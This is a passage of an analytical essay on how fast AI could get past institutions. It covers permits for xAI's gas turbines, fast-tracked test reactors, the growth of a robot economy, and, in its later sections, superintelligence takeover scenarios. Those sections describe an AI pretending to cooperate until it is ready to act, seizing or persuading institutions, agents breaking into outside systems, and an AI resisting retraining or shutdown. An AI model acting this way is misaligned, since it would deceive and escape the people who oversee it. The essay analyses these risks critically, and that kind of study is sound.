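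In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) randomly assigned 572 people in Germany to read about decisions made by EU politicians, by AI alone, or by politicians and AI together. Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic. They rated the process and the results about the same whether or not AI helped the politicians, but they tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. This supports integration over bypass, at least for elected bodies. The study measured opinions about a hypothetical system, though, so it can't show whether people would disobey a real one.

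*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Half of the workers got their lists of goods to collect from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the other half got them from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups. The workers who got their lists from the machine rated the assignments as fairer by about one standard deviation, a very large difference, and collected goods 16% to 18% more efficiently. A second experiment with other workers had similar results.

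The warehouse findings may apply better to Albania's tenders than the German survey's do, because workers might suspect a human supervisor of giving friends the easy lists of goods, just as bidders might suspect an official of favouring a firm that has paid a bribe. But a list of goods matters much less than a public contract, and the workers had already accepted their employer's right to assign tasks.

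Someone who thinks distrust is just a habit could also cite *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024). About 9,000 people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for bank loans and pretrial release, after seeing how often each made mistakes. When the error rates were equal, people leaned towards humans. Those who preferred humans mainly expected them to perform better in practice, and those who preferred algorithms expected the same of algorithms. Both groups held both kinds of decision-maker to much the same standard. If distrust mostly reflects expectations about performance, years of good results might persuade many of the doubters.

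The law can change along with habits. Since 2017, Germany's federal law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions where another law permits them and the authority has no discretion. Once officials have set the formula for a fee, citizens may care more about being charged the right amount quickly than about who calculated it. A legislature could allow automation of harder decisions as systems improve.

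But good results can build trust only if people agree on what a good result is. People mostly agree about crashes, and could probably agree on whether an AI had calculated a fee correctly. They don't agree on whether the government should repeal a pollution rule, and a more accurate forecast of the costs and deaths would not settle how to weigh one against the other. Voters who dislike an AI's answer can't vote the AI out, but they can remove a minister if one remains responsible for it.

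Habit probably explains much of the resistance to AI in routine decisions, and governments that keep honest records of AI's errors could overcome that resistance within years. Legitimacy looks like a lasting constraint on AI in disputed decisions, because people also want a say in what the government is trying to achieve. An AI could shorten the argument by showing which disagreements are about facts, but someone the public accepts as entitled to decide would still have to settle the rest.

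## Data centres, test reactors and special zones built outside the usual rules

Trump and Rama had trouble handing public decisions to AI, but a government can speed up a private building project without doing so, by interpreting a rule generously or moving the project to a different regulator. American officials did both between 2024 and 2026. With their support, Elon Musk's AI company xAI built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in four months, and several start-ups switched on experimental nuclear reactors in just over a year. People did most of this work, so these projects mainly show how much of the construction time that seems incompressible can be cut with money and political backing.

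### Four months in Memphis

Colossus, xAI's first large cluster of chips for training AI, was running by the beginning of September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk said the work had taken 122 days from start to finish. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, outsiders had told the company it would take 24 months, about six times as long. The company then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. It attributes the speed to taking over the project itself and dropping every step it considered unnecessary. If that is right, much of the 24 months was due to habit, and a planner clever enough to question each step could have saved that time anywhere.

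The 122 days exclude some of the preparation. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent the project's opponents, describes months of private negotiations between local officials and the company before the public announcement on June 5. xAI also moved into an empty appliance factory, so it didn't have to construct a building. It had powerful political allies as well, and its *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis* names the mayors of the city and the county, Tennessee's governor and a US senator among the people it worked with closely.

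### Turbines first, permits later

The local grid could not supply such a large cluster at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, normally requires a permit before a company builds a power plant of this size. The Shelby County Health Department held that turbines staying less than a year didn't need one.

xAI applied for a permit in January 2025. By then it had been running turbines for about six months, eventually as many as 35, with no equipment to limit the emissions that cause smog, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. Hundreds of people came to a public meeting in April, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. The department granted it in July anyway, for 15 turbines, and xAI removed the other 20. The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed,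 but a county board ended the appeal in December by six votes to one, Tri-State Defender reported. According to SELC, the board's reason was that the dispute had become moot.

The permit took about six months from application to approval. If xAI had applied on the day of the public announcement and the department had worked at the same pace, the company would have had its permit in December 2024, three months after Colossus started. Not waiting for the permit therefore gained xAI about three months of full operation. An AI that wrote the application in an hour could not have saved those months, because the time went to the department's review, the public meeting and the objections.

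A year later xAI did the same thing on a larger scale. Its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, gets power from a plant about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the plant's turbines would not need a permit either, because they would sit on trailers and stay for less than 12 months. The company started with 18 turbines. It had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and later reached 69.

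| | Memphis | Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| First turbines | Summer 2024 | August 2025 |
| Most turbines without a permit | About 35 | 69 |
| Permit application | January 2025, for 15 turbines | January 2026, for 41 turbines |
| Permit granted | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Board rejects opponents' appeal | December 2025 | November 2026 |

Mississippi needed only 55 days to approve the 41 permanent turbines, although nobody had spoken in favour of them at a three-hour hearing, SELC writes. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reports that the state's permit board upheld the decision after a two-day hearing in November. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.)

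### What the courts have decided

The NAACP sued over the temporary turbines in federal court in April 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce it. In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case. Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's AI chief supported the request. The Justice Department called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

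On October 19, Judge Debra Brown refused the federal government's bid to end the lawsuit. She wrote that Congress had intended people to be able to sue when governments chose not to enforce the law. Eleven days later she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The regulator replied that her order did not bind it because it was not a party to the case. On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

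xAI has lost the main legal argument so far, but no court has ordered it to switch off a turbine. The NAACP asked for such an order in May. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that Brown had still not ruled on the request almost six months later. Legal delay helped the company throughout. The NAACP had to send a warning and wait 60 days before suing, and it filed on the sixtieth day. An AI lawyer could have written the complaint overnight but would still have had to wait. SELC says xAI added six more turbines during those 60 days.

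The possible penalties depend on how the court counts violations. The NAACP wants up to $124,426 a day for each one. If the whole plant counts as one violation, a year of penalties would total $45 million, or about 0.2% of the $20 billion that xAI has said it will invest in Southaven. If each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint counts separately, the total would be $1.2 billion, or 6%. A company racing to train its next model would probably pay the smaller sum without much thought.

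The turbines are hard to classify as either an authorised or an unauthorised bypass, because a regulator told xAI that it needed no permit, but on Brown's reading of federal law the regulator had no power to exempt it. Some of the company's other building work had even less official approval. Mississippi alleges that xAI began construction on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from runoff, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The company told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million.

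Legal pressure changed what xAI built, but only late. Under an agreement with the state, xAI must remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permitted 1.2-gigawatt power plant, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. The permit for that plant took less than two months, but the switch to it will end about 16 months after the permit. Once the state was no longer an obstacle, the supply of machines set the pace. The regulator has already let some of the temporary turbines stay five months longer because the permanent ones are late. Waits for some large gas turbines now exceed five years. SpaceX has started making turbine blades itself to get generators sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

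### Four reactors by the Fourth of July

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States, and its reviews usually take years. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that opened another route for test reactors, through authorisation by the Department of Energy. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. As with the emergency authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines, the government was clearly entitled to open this bypass.

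Four reactors made the deadline, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*.

| Company and reactor | Critical on | Place | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | June 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor pilot |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | June 18 | Test site in Utah | Reactor pilot |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory | Launch Pad |
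| Aalo Atomics, Critical Test Reactor | July 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor pilot |

The Department of Energy (2026) declared the goal met after the third reactor, although one of the three, Unity, belonged to a separate initiative called Launch Pad. Aalo then brought the pilot's own total to three at 12:20 a.m. on the last possible day, which met the goal without counting Unity. The department had originally chosen 11 projects for the pilot, and most of them missed the deadline.

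This is still very fast. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. *The Race to Criticality*, a newsletter article by genathekernel, reports that Deployable says it took about 150 days from the start of its project. The reactors' small size helped a great deal. Deployable drove its reactor from Texas to Idaho in a pickup truck, and the Air Force flew Valar's to Utah in three cargo planes, a kind of state backing few start-ups can count on.

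Criticality is also an early milestone. Aalo's test reactor runs at close to zero power, so it produces almost no heat and little radioactive waste, and an accident would do far less harm than one at a working power station. The department could reasonably accept less evidence for such a reactor, so the department's speed is a poor guide to how fast anyone could safely approve a full-power one. Valar has gone further than the others by using its reactor to power one Nvidia chip on July 1.

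Before Aalo can sell electricity, it has to test a cooling system that circulates 60,000 pounds of liquid sodium, connect it to a nuclear core, and run the two together at full power, including for 100 hours straight. It hopes to generate power in 2027. Its commercial product, a group of five reactors that produces 50 megawatts, will still need NRC approval. Matching the gas plant that xAI is building would take 24 of these groups, or 120 reactors. Each would need fuel from a supply chain that has never had to serve so many new designs.

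### How much the paperwork shrank

AI played a part in Aalo's approvals. Microsoft, which sells AI software for drafting permit documents, says the software cut the time-consuming permitting work at Aalo by 92% and would save Aalo an estimated $80 million a year. The 92% figure doesn't show how long the work took before, or how much of the saving came from dealing with the Department of Energy instead of the NRC.

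Even if the figure is exactly right, it applies to only part of the schedule. Suppose, as an invented example, that permitting would have taken Aalo 12 months without AI, and that the actual eight months of construction could begin only afterwards. AI would have cut the total from 20 months to about 9, and perfect software would save less than one month more. If Aalo could build and do its paperwork at the same time, AI would cut the total from 12 months to 8, and nearly all of the remaining schedule would be construction.

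People also still gave some of the approvals. The department did a final readiness assessment, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright personally signed the permission to load fuel. Operators then added the fuel a little at a time, checking at each step that the neutron readings matched the model's predictions. AI could make the predictions more accurate, and perhaps justify larger steps, but someone still has to load the fuel and take the readings.

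The two projects removed different parts of the delay. xAI skipped a regulatory wait and paid heavily for equipment. The reactor companies had help with their documents and a friendlier regulator. AI did not shorten the time needed to make turbines or fuel in either case.

### From one exception to a whole zone

A special economic zone is an area where a government suspends some of its ordinary rules to attract industry. China opened its first four in 1980, the best known in Shenzhen. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments create zones where superintelligent AI can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. The AI designs robots so quickly that physical production becomes the bottleneck, and the AI's developer buys car factories to increase it. American plants make roughly a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month.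 In the scenario, production rises to a million robots a month within about half a year.

xAI's turbines suggest two weaknesses in the plan. First, smoke and noise cross a zone's border. The Southaven plant serves a data centre in another state, and the plant's neighbours have brought a separate lawsuit over the constant noise. Second, factories inside a zone depend on suppliers outside it, who still have to follow the ordinary rules. Even if a zone waived every permit for a power plant, it could still wait years for the turbines.

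### How fast robots could build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast such an economy could grow. They assume that AI can already do essentially all cognitive work, and describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who do what it tells them. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
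2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. With physical technology like today's, they estimate that the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. These might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The third estimate relies on comparisons with living things, which copy themselves that fast, and on experience curves, the tendency for a product to get cheaper by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Nobody has built such machines, so the second stage matters more for judging whether robots could outpace institutions.

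A one-year doubling time has to apply to everything the robots use. If robot factories could double in a year but chip plants and mines needed three, growth would soon fall to the slower pace, unless engineers found designs that needed fewer chips and less mined material. AI would be good at finding such designs. SpaceX's decision to make its own turbine blades is a small human example of the same response.

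To see what the doubling time does, suppose that half of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers do mainly physical jobs, and that one robot replaces one of them. Start with a million robots, which the converted car factories in *AI 2027* would make in ten months. Matching a tenth of human physical labour would take 180 million robots. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2\frac{180\text{ million}}{1\text{ million}} \approx 7.5.$$

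At Davidson and Hadshar's rate of one doubling a year, that takes seven and a half years. For comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counted 9% more industrial robots in use in 2024 than in 2023, a pace that doubles the stock about every eight years.

| Share of human physical labour | Robots needed | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 million | 4.2 | 4 years | 33 years |
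| 10% | 180 million | 7.5 | 7.5 years | 60 years |
| 100% | 1.8 billion | 10.8 | 11 years | 87 years |

The other assumptions affect the result much less. If each robot did the work of four people because it could run day and night, the system would need two fewer doublings, which would save two years at the faster rate.

Permits can matter more than any of this if companies need them often. If approval takes six months and the government approves an entire zone once, robots reach the 10% mark after 8 years instead of 7.5. If every new round of factories has to wait six months before construction, each doubling takes a year and a half, and robots reach the same mark after more than 11 years. The main attraction of a zone is that it replaces a delay at every doubling with a single delay. Regulators could also remove much of the recurring delay, without waiving any rule, by letting companies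 apply for the next factory while they build the current one.

### Would competition defeat regulation?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI that can replace human labour might raise the world's economic growth roughly tenfold, to around 30% a year. Regulation is one of the nine objections they consider. They weigh the obstacles regulators could create against governments' incentives to allow automation. A government that forbids it gives up an enormous amount of income, and rival states may not forbid it. Erdil and Besiroglu find this argument strong but not conclusive, and they list the intensity of regulation among the main open questions.

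If one country grows by 30% a year and an equally rich neighbour by 3%, the first is about ten times as rich after a decade. Few governments would accept falling that far behind, especially if the richer country could use its robot factories to make weapons.

In his interview with Patel, Amodei argued that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is clearly better and that companies can profit from. His example was the sale of advanced chips to China, which he wants the United States to prevent. He believes the sales continue because so much money depends on them. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the higher barriers around robots and factories to hold either.

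xAI's experience mostly supports them. It won its permits against nearly unanimous public comment, and two governments defended it in court. But local opponents elsewhere have done better. In Springfield, Missouri, a developer asked a judge to suspend the city's moratorium on data centres and lost in November 2026, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). In a similar suit a month earlier, a court had blocked the moratorium in Benton County. A local ban seldom stops an industry, since a developer can build in the next county. It can still send the project to whichever place objects least, which seems to suit the people who want zones.

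National restrictions are better evidence against the argument, because some have survived for decades even though countries without them gained a lot. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987, while neighbouring France came to get most of its electricity from reactors. Germany shut its last three reactors in 2023, during an energy crisis. The European Union has approved very few genetically modified crops for its farmers to grow since the late 1990s, though farmers in North and South America planted several on a vast scale.

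These countries could refuse because they gave up fairly little. Italy bought French electricity, and European farmers feed their animals imported genetically modified soya. No rival became ten times richer or gained a military advantage from nuclear power or modified crops. If robots doubled every year, a country that refused them would soon give up far more, so the nuclear and farming examples probably overstate how long a national ban on robot factories would last.

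But a ban is easiest to keep in the early years. After three years of doubling from a million, eight million robots would be doing the work of less than half a percent of the world's physical workers. A country that refused to take part would hardly notice a difference in income, though it would already be three doublings behind. Its voters would have to judge the danger of falling behind from a forecast, while the evidence in front of them would be noisy factories and threatened jobs. Governments might do better to pay for consent. Memphis's city council, for instance, voted to spend a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI on the neighbourhoods closest to the company's sites.

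Competition therefore seems likely to overcome local objections wherever a national government wants a project badly enough, and to weaken national bans once rivals are visibly ahead. Courts fit this pattern less well, because they can rule against both the company and the government that supports it, but they are slow. Brown rejected Mississippi's exemption for the turbines 15 months after the regulator had offered it, enough time for a robot economy that doubled every year to grow to 2.4 times its original size.

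## A superintelligence that acts without permission

Even in *AI 2027*, the robot factories begin with a government agreeing to set up a zone for them. The most radical claim about slow adoption is that a superintelligence would not need anyone's agreement, because nobody would have to adopt it. It could pursue a goal by itself and win over, build around or overpower any slow institutions in its way. On this view, evidence of slow adoption applies to the weaker AI systems that come first but has little bearing on superintelligence, the system that matters most.

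### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The central idea is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted in Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). The advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today (EA Forum, 2020).

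Put together, the two books' argument goes roughly like this:

1. One AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and pulls ahead of its rivals faster than they can follow.
2. Through computer networks, it gains money, computing power and human helpers.
3. It uses them to develop technology that nobody else has.
4. Its lead becomes decisive, and it can then do what it wants whether or not any institution consents.

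The next post in the series, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would matter most for a takeover: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. It also describes a covert preparation stage in which the AI pretends to cooperate until it is ready. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a hacking superpower is by definition already better at hacking than everyone else combined, so the difficult question is how it would become that capable.

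Yudkowsky and Soares are surer of the outcome than of the path. They compare humanity to someone playing a top chess program, who can't predict its moves but can safely predict losing. Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that they don't claim to know when or how anyone will build a superintelligence. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on their book's website, argues that an AI could get control of robots through hacking or deception, or companies might simply put it in charge of them, or it might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

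The chess comparison holds for prediction, but both players in chess start with the same pieces. A program that started with a king and one pawn would lose to a decent amateur with a full set. The argument therefore depends on what resources the AI starts with and how quickly it could get more.

### Persuade, build or seize

A superintelligence could get past an institution by three routes, which people often run together.

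A superintelligence could persuade officials to change the rules, as the AI Futures Project expects. If the officials understand what they are approving and have the power to approve it, the change is an authorised bypass, like Utah's. If the AI deceives them, the documents may look valid, but the decision has little legitimacy.

A superintelligence could also build its own factories, laboratories and power stations and leave the existing ones alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects this because he thinks its main limit would eventually be its inability to act directly on the physical world. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarises, he predicts that it would then put its resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. Much of this could be legal if the AI's owners bought the land and got the permits.

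Finally, it could seize control by taking over the institution or destroying its ability to resist, which would be an unauthorised bypass from the start.

The routes can support each other, as a dispute among readers of Grace's post shows. One reader offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a decisive advantage, since each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too, and that it might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterward. He is right that a takeover needn't look like robots fighting people. But a conqueror who relies on allies still has to win and keep their support, so the Spanish example is better evidence for exploiting existing institutions than for doing without them.

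### How large the lead would have to be

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts the first step of the argument. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, he notes that new technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or alliance, before a small group can use them to dominate everyone else. The group normally gains more by selling the technology. He estimates that a team with a $1 billion budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

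AI companies have grown so much since 2014 that the required jump is now smaller. A 10,000-fold increase would have brought Christiano's team to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output at the time. OpenAI, whose annual revenue Axios reported as nearly $70 billion, would reach $10 trillion with an increase of about 140-fold, though revenue is a rough stand-in for productive capacity.

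How a company could get so far ahead depends on the speed of progress. If productivity doubles every $d$ days and the leader is $L$ days ahead of its nearest rival, the leader is

$$2^{L/d}$$

times as productive. With a lead of six months and a doubling every four months, that is a factor of only 2.8. For the same lead to be worth a factor of 140, productivity would have to double about every 25 days, and for a factor of 10,000, every two weeks. Bostrom's historical examples of technological races had gaps of a few months to a few years, so his case needs progress that is much faster than anything in those races. He expects it to be, because an AI that improves itself gets better at improving itself. A rival that began the same process slightly later could then be far behind when the leader finished.

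An AI might be able to dominate the world without outproducing it. One reader replied to Christiano that an AI would only need to overcome the relevant armies, or could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that an AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of a company that rich than to let it steal theirs. Bostrom thinks governments would want to monitor or take over leading projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, though a small project designed to be secret could escape notice. Today's leading developers depend on enormous data centres, which are easy to find, but it is much harder to know what the AI inside them is planning.

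Even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. Grace's readers disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that a quick attack on Soviet cities might have worked. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to establish a singleton, his term for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. That is plausible for an AI that is willing to gamble and doesn't need a cabinet's approval. American restraint is then weaker evidence that an AI would hold back, but the first AI to pull ahead might still not have a large enough lead to win.

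### Whether intelligence brings power

*Superintelligence 8* also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity brought humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

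A commenter on the post suggests that people became powerful mainly because they got better at passing on knowledge. This weakens the link between individual intelligence and power, but it doesn't make AI much less worrying, since copies of an AI could share knowledge far more easily than people do.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should measure power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so it makes people more powerful too. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI alone and people with AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI alone would be meaningfully more capable.

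In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the danger into two steps. Rising capability might give AI systems more power, and that power might lead to a loss of human control. Since they expect capability to keep rising, they want to prevent it from giving AI systems more power, for example by limiting each system's access to what its task requires and monitoring what it does. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think this will fail, and instead try to ensure that a powerful AI would not act against people.

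The distinction between capability and power is useful, because an AI that can design a perfect tax system can't collect any tax. But it protects people only as long as they contribute something when working with an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, because fast calculation seldom decides the outcome. If they are wrong about strategy or weapons design, a general who has an AI will have power only to the extent that the AI is loyal.

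The AI Futures Project accepts that access limits and monitoring are useful for early systems, but compares relying on them against a superintelligence to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. It also doubts that humans could always use one AI to defend against another, because if both were working against their owners, they might make a deal with each other.

Rivalry between AIs is one of the better reasons to doubt a takeover. Grace notes that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people controlled them and used them for different purposes. Separate AIs would have to trust each other before they could act together, and each might gain by exposing the other. But nobody can observe in advance how such systems would bargain.

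### What it would still need from people

A superintelligence would run on chips in a data centre. In a comment thread at the newsletter Understanding AI, readers discuss how much data centres depend on human workers who drive delivery trucks and replace failing servers. One reader suggests banning humanoid robots, partly so that computers would still need people.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI as one that has factories, mines, chip plants and robots to operate them all, and can keep growing without any human labour. If a plague killed everyone, it could maintain its power stations and repair whatever broke down. No AI is close to this, and even if robot factories doubled every year, replacing human workers would take several years. An AI that attacked people before then would disrupt its own supply of electricity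 and spare parts.

Dependence on workers has also restrained human leaders. *Liberty by Design* argues that companies, governments and armies fail if people stop working for them, and that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. A commander with a fully automated army would not face such refusals. An AI that depended on human workers would be restrained in the same way, but only where people could tell that something was wrong. Power station workers, for example, supply electricity to any paying customer, and most of them would have no reason to walk out if an AI in one customer's data centre had begun to pursue its own plan.

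New technology also takes time to build and test, as a commenter in another Understanding AI thread says of rockets. Supporters of the takeover argument can reply that better thinkers need fewer experiments and would choose technologies that are quick to test. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more probably depends on the technology.

Incompressible time is also likely to delay harm less than it delays benefits. Moderna needed most of a year to show that its vaccine was safe and effective. An AI that wanted to cure people would need most of that information even if it ignored the regulator, but an AI that didn't care whom it hurt could skip the safety tests and tolerate many failures.

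### Talking people round

Persuasion avoids many of these physical limits, and there is now good evidence that AI is better at it than people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

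| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | Extra change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

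The debaters had favourable conditions. Four of them were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

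In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a human canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from the first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

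These results are evidence against the idea that skilled humans are already near the limit of persuasion. The AI Futures Project had argued that there was no reason to set the limit at the best performance yet seen, and on this kind of task it was right. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a narrower prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had already objected to tests in which people gave a small bonus to charity, since people often do that willingly. Giving part of an unexpected pound to a cause most people like is a mild sacrifice, and nobody in the experiments had to risk a job or break the law.

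### From a donation to a decision

A donor can decide alone and at once. An institution spreads important decisions over several people, who can consult each other, ask for evidence and change their minds before anything happens. Suppose that a decision needs the agreement of five officials who all start out opposed. In the experiments, AI brought 48% of participants who had opposed a policy round to supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. If each official were as easy to persuade as those participants, and they decided independently, the chance of winning over all five would be

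$$0.48^5 \approx 2.5\%.$$

If three of the five were enough, the chance would be about 46%. The decision rule can therefore matter more than the persuader's skill. The AI's advantage would still be valuable, because the best human group's 34% gives a 22% chance of winning a majority.

Real officials should be harder to persuade than paid volunteers in a survey, because they know more about the subject and have something to lose. They also hear from the other side, which can use AI too. An office that limits the length of submissions and takes a week to check them removes some of the advantage of writing fast. Persuasion that fades is also less useful when a plan needs approval in March, a budget in June and cooperation for years afterwards.

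A superintelligence would have ways around some of these obstacles. It could talk to the same officials every day, choose the most receptive ones, or influence who got the job. It would also presumably argue better than the models in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the long-term effect may depend on how often people converse with AI. It would therefore be rash to conclude that institutions are safe from persuasion. But the evidence so far concerns short conversations with strangers, and directing a ministry is much harder than shifting an opinion.

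Some of the persuasion might also be welcome. If an AI showed a regulator that a waiting period protected nobody, and the regulator checked the argument and dropped the rule, the institution would have worked as it should. The same conversation would be dangerous if the regulator could no longer tell whether the argument was true.

### Whether it would choose to break the rules

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents got into outside computer systems without authorisation. This shows that AI far short of superintelligence can cross boundaries without permission, and that doing so doesn't require a plan to gain power. These incidents don't show that an AI could keep control of an institution after its staff had noticed the intrusion and stopped following the AI's instructions.

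The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law could make cooperation more attractive to an AI than acting without permission. At present an AI owns nothing, and its developer may retrain it or switch it off. If its goals differ from the developer's, it has little to lose by resisting. People who expect resistance have a reason to shut it down first, which gives the AI a reason to act even earlier. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

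One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then pursue some of its goals by trading with people, and it would lose all the trade it could otherwise expect if it attacked them. Courts would also make promises between people and AIs more believable. Currently, a company that promises to let an AI keep part of its earnings can later change its mind, and the AI has no legal remedy.

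The main objection is that trade may be better than isolation but worse than conquest for a strong enough AI. A simple calculation shows when each side of the argument has the upper hand. Let $s$ be the share of the world's resources that an AI expects to get lawfully, $p$ its chance of success if it tries to seize everything, and $d$ the fraction that the conflict would destroy. If failure leaves it with nothing and it doesn't mind risk, it does better by obeying the law when

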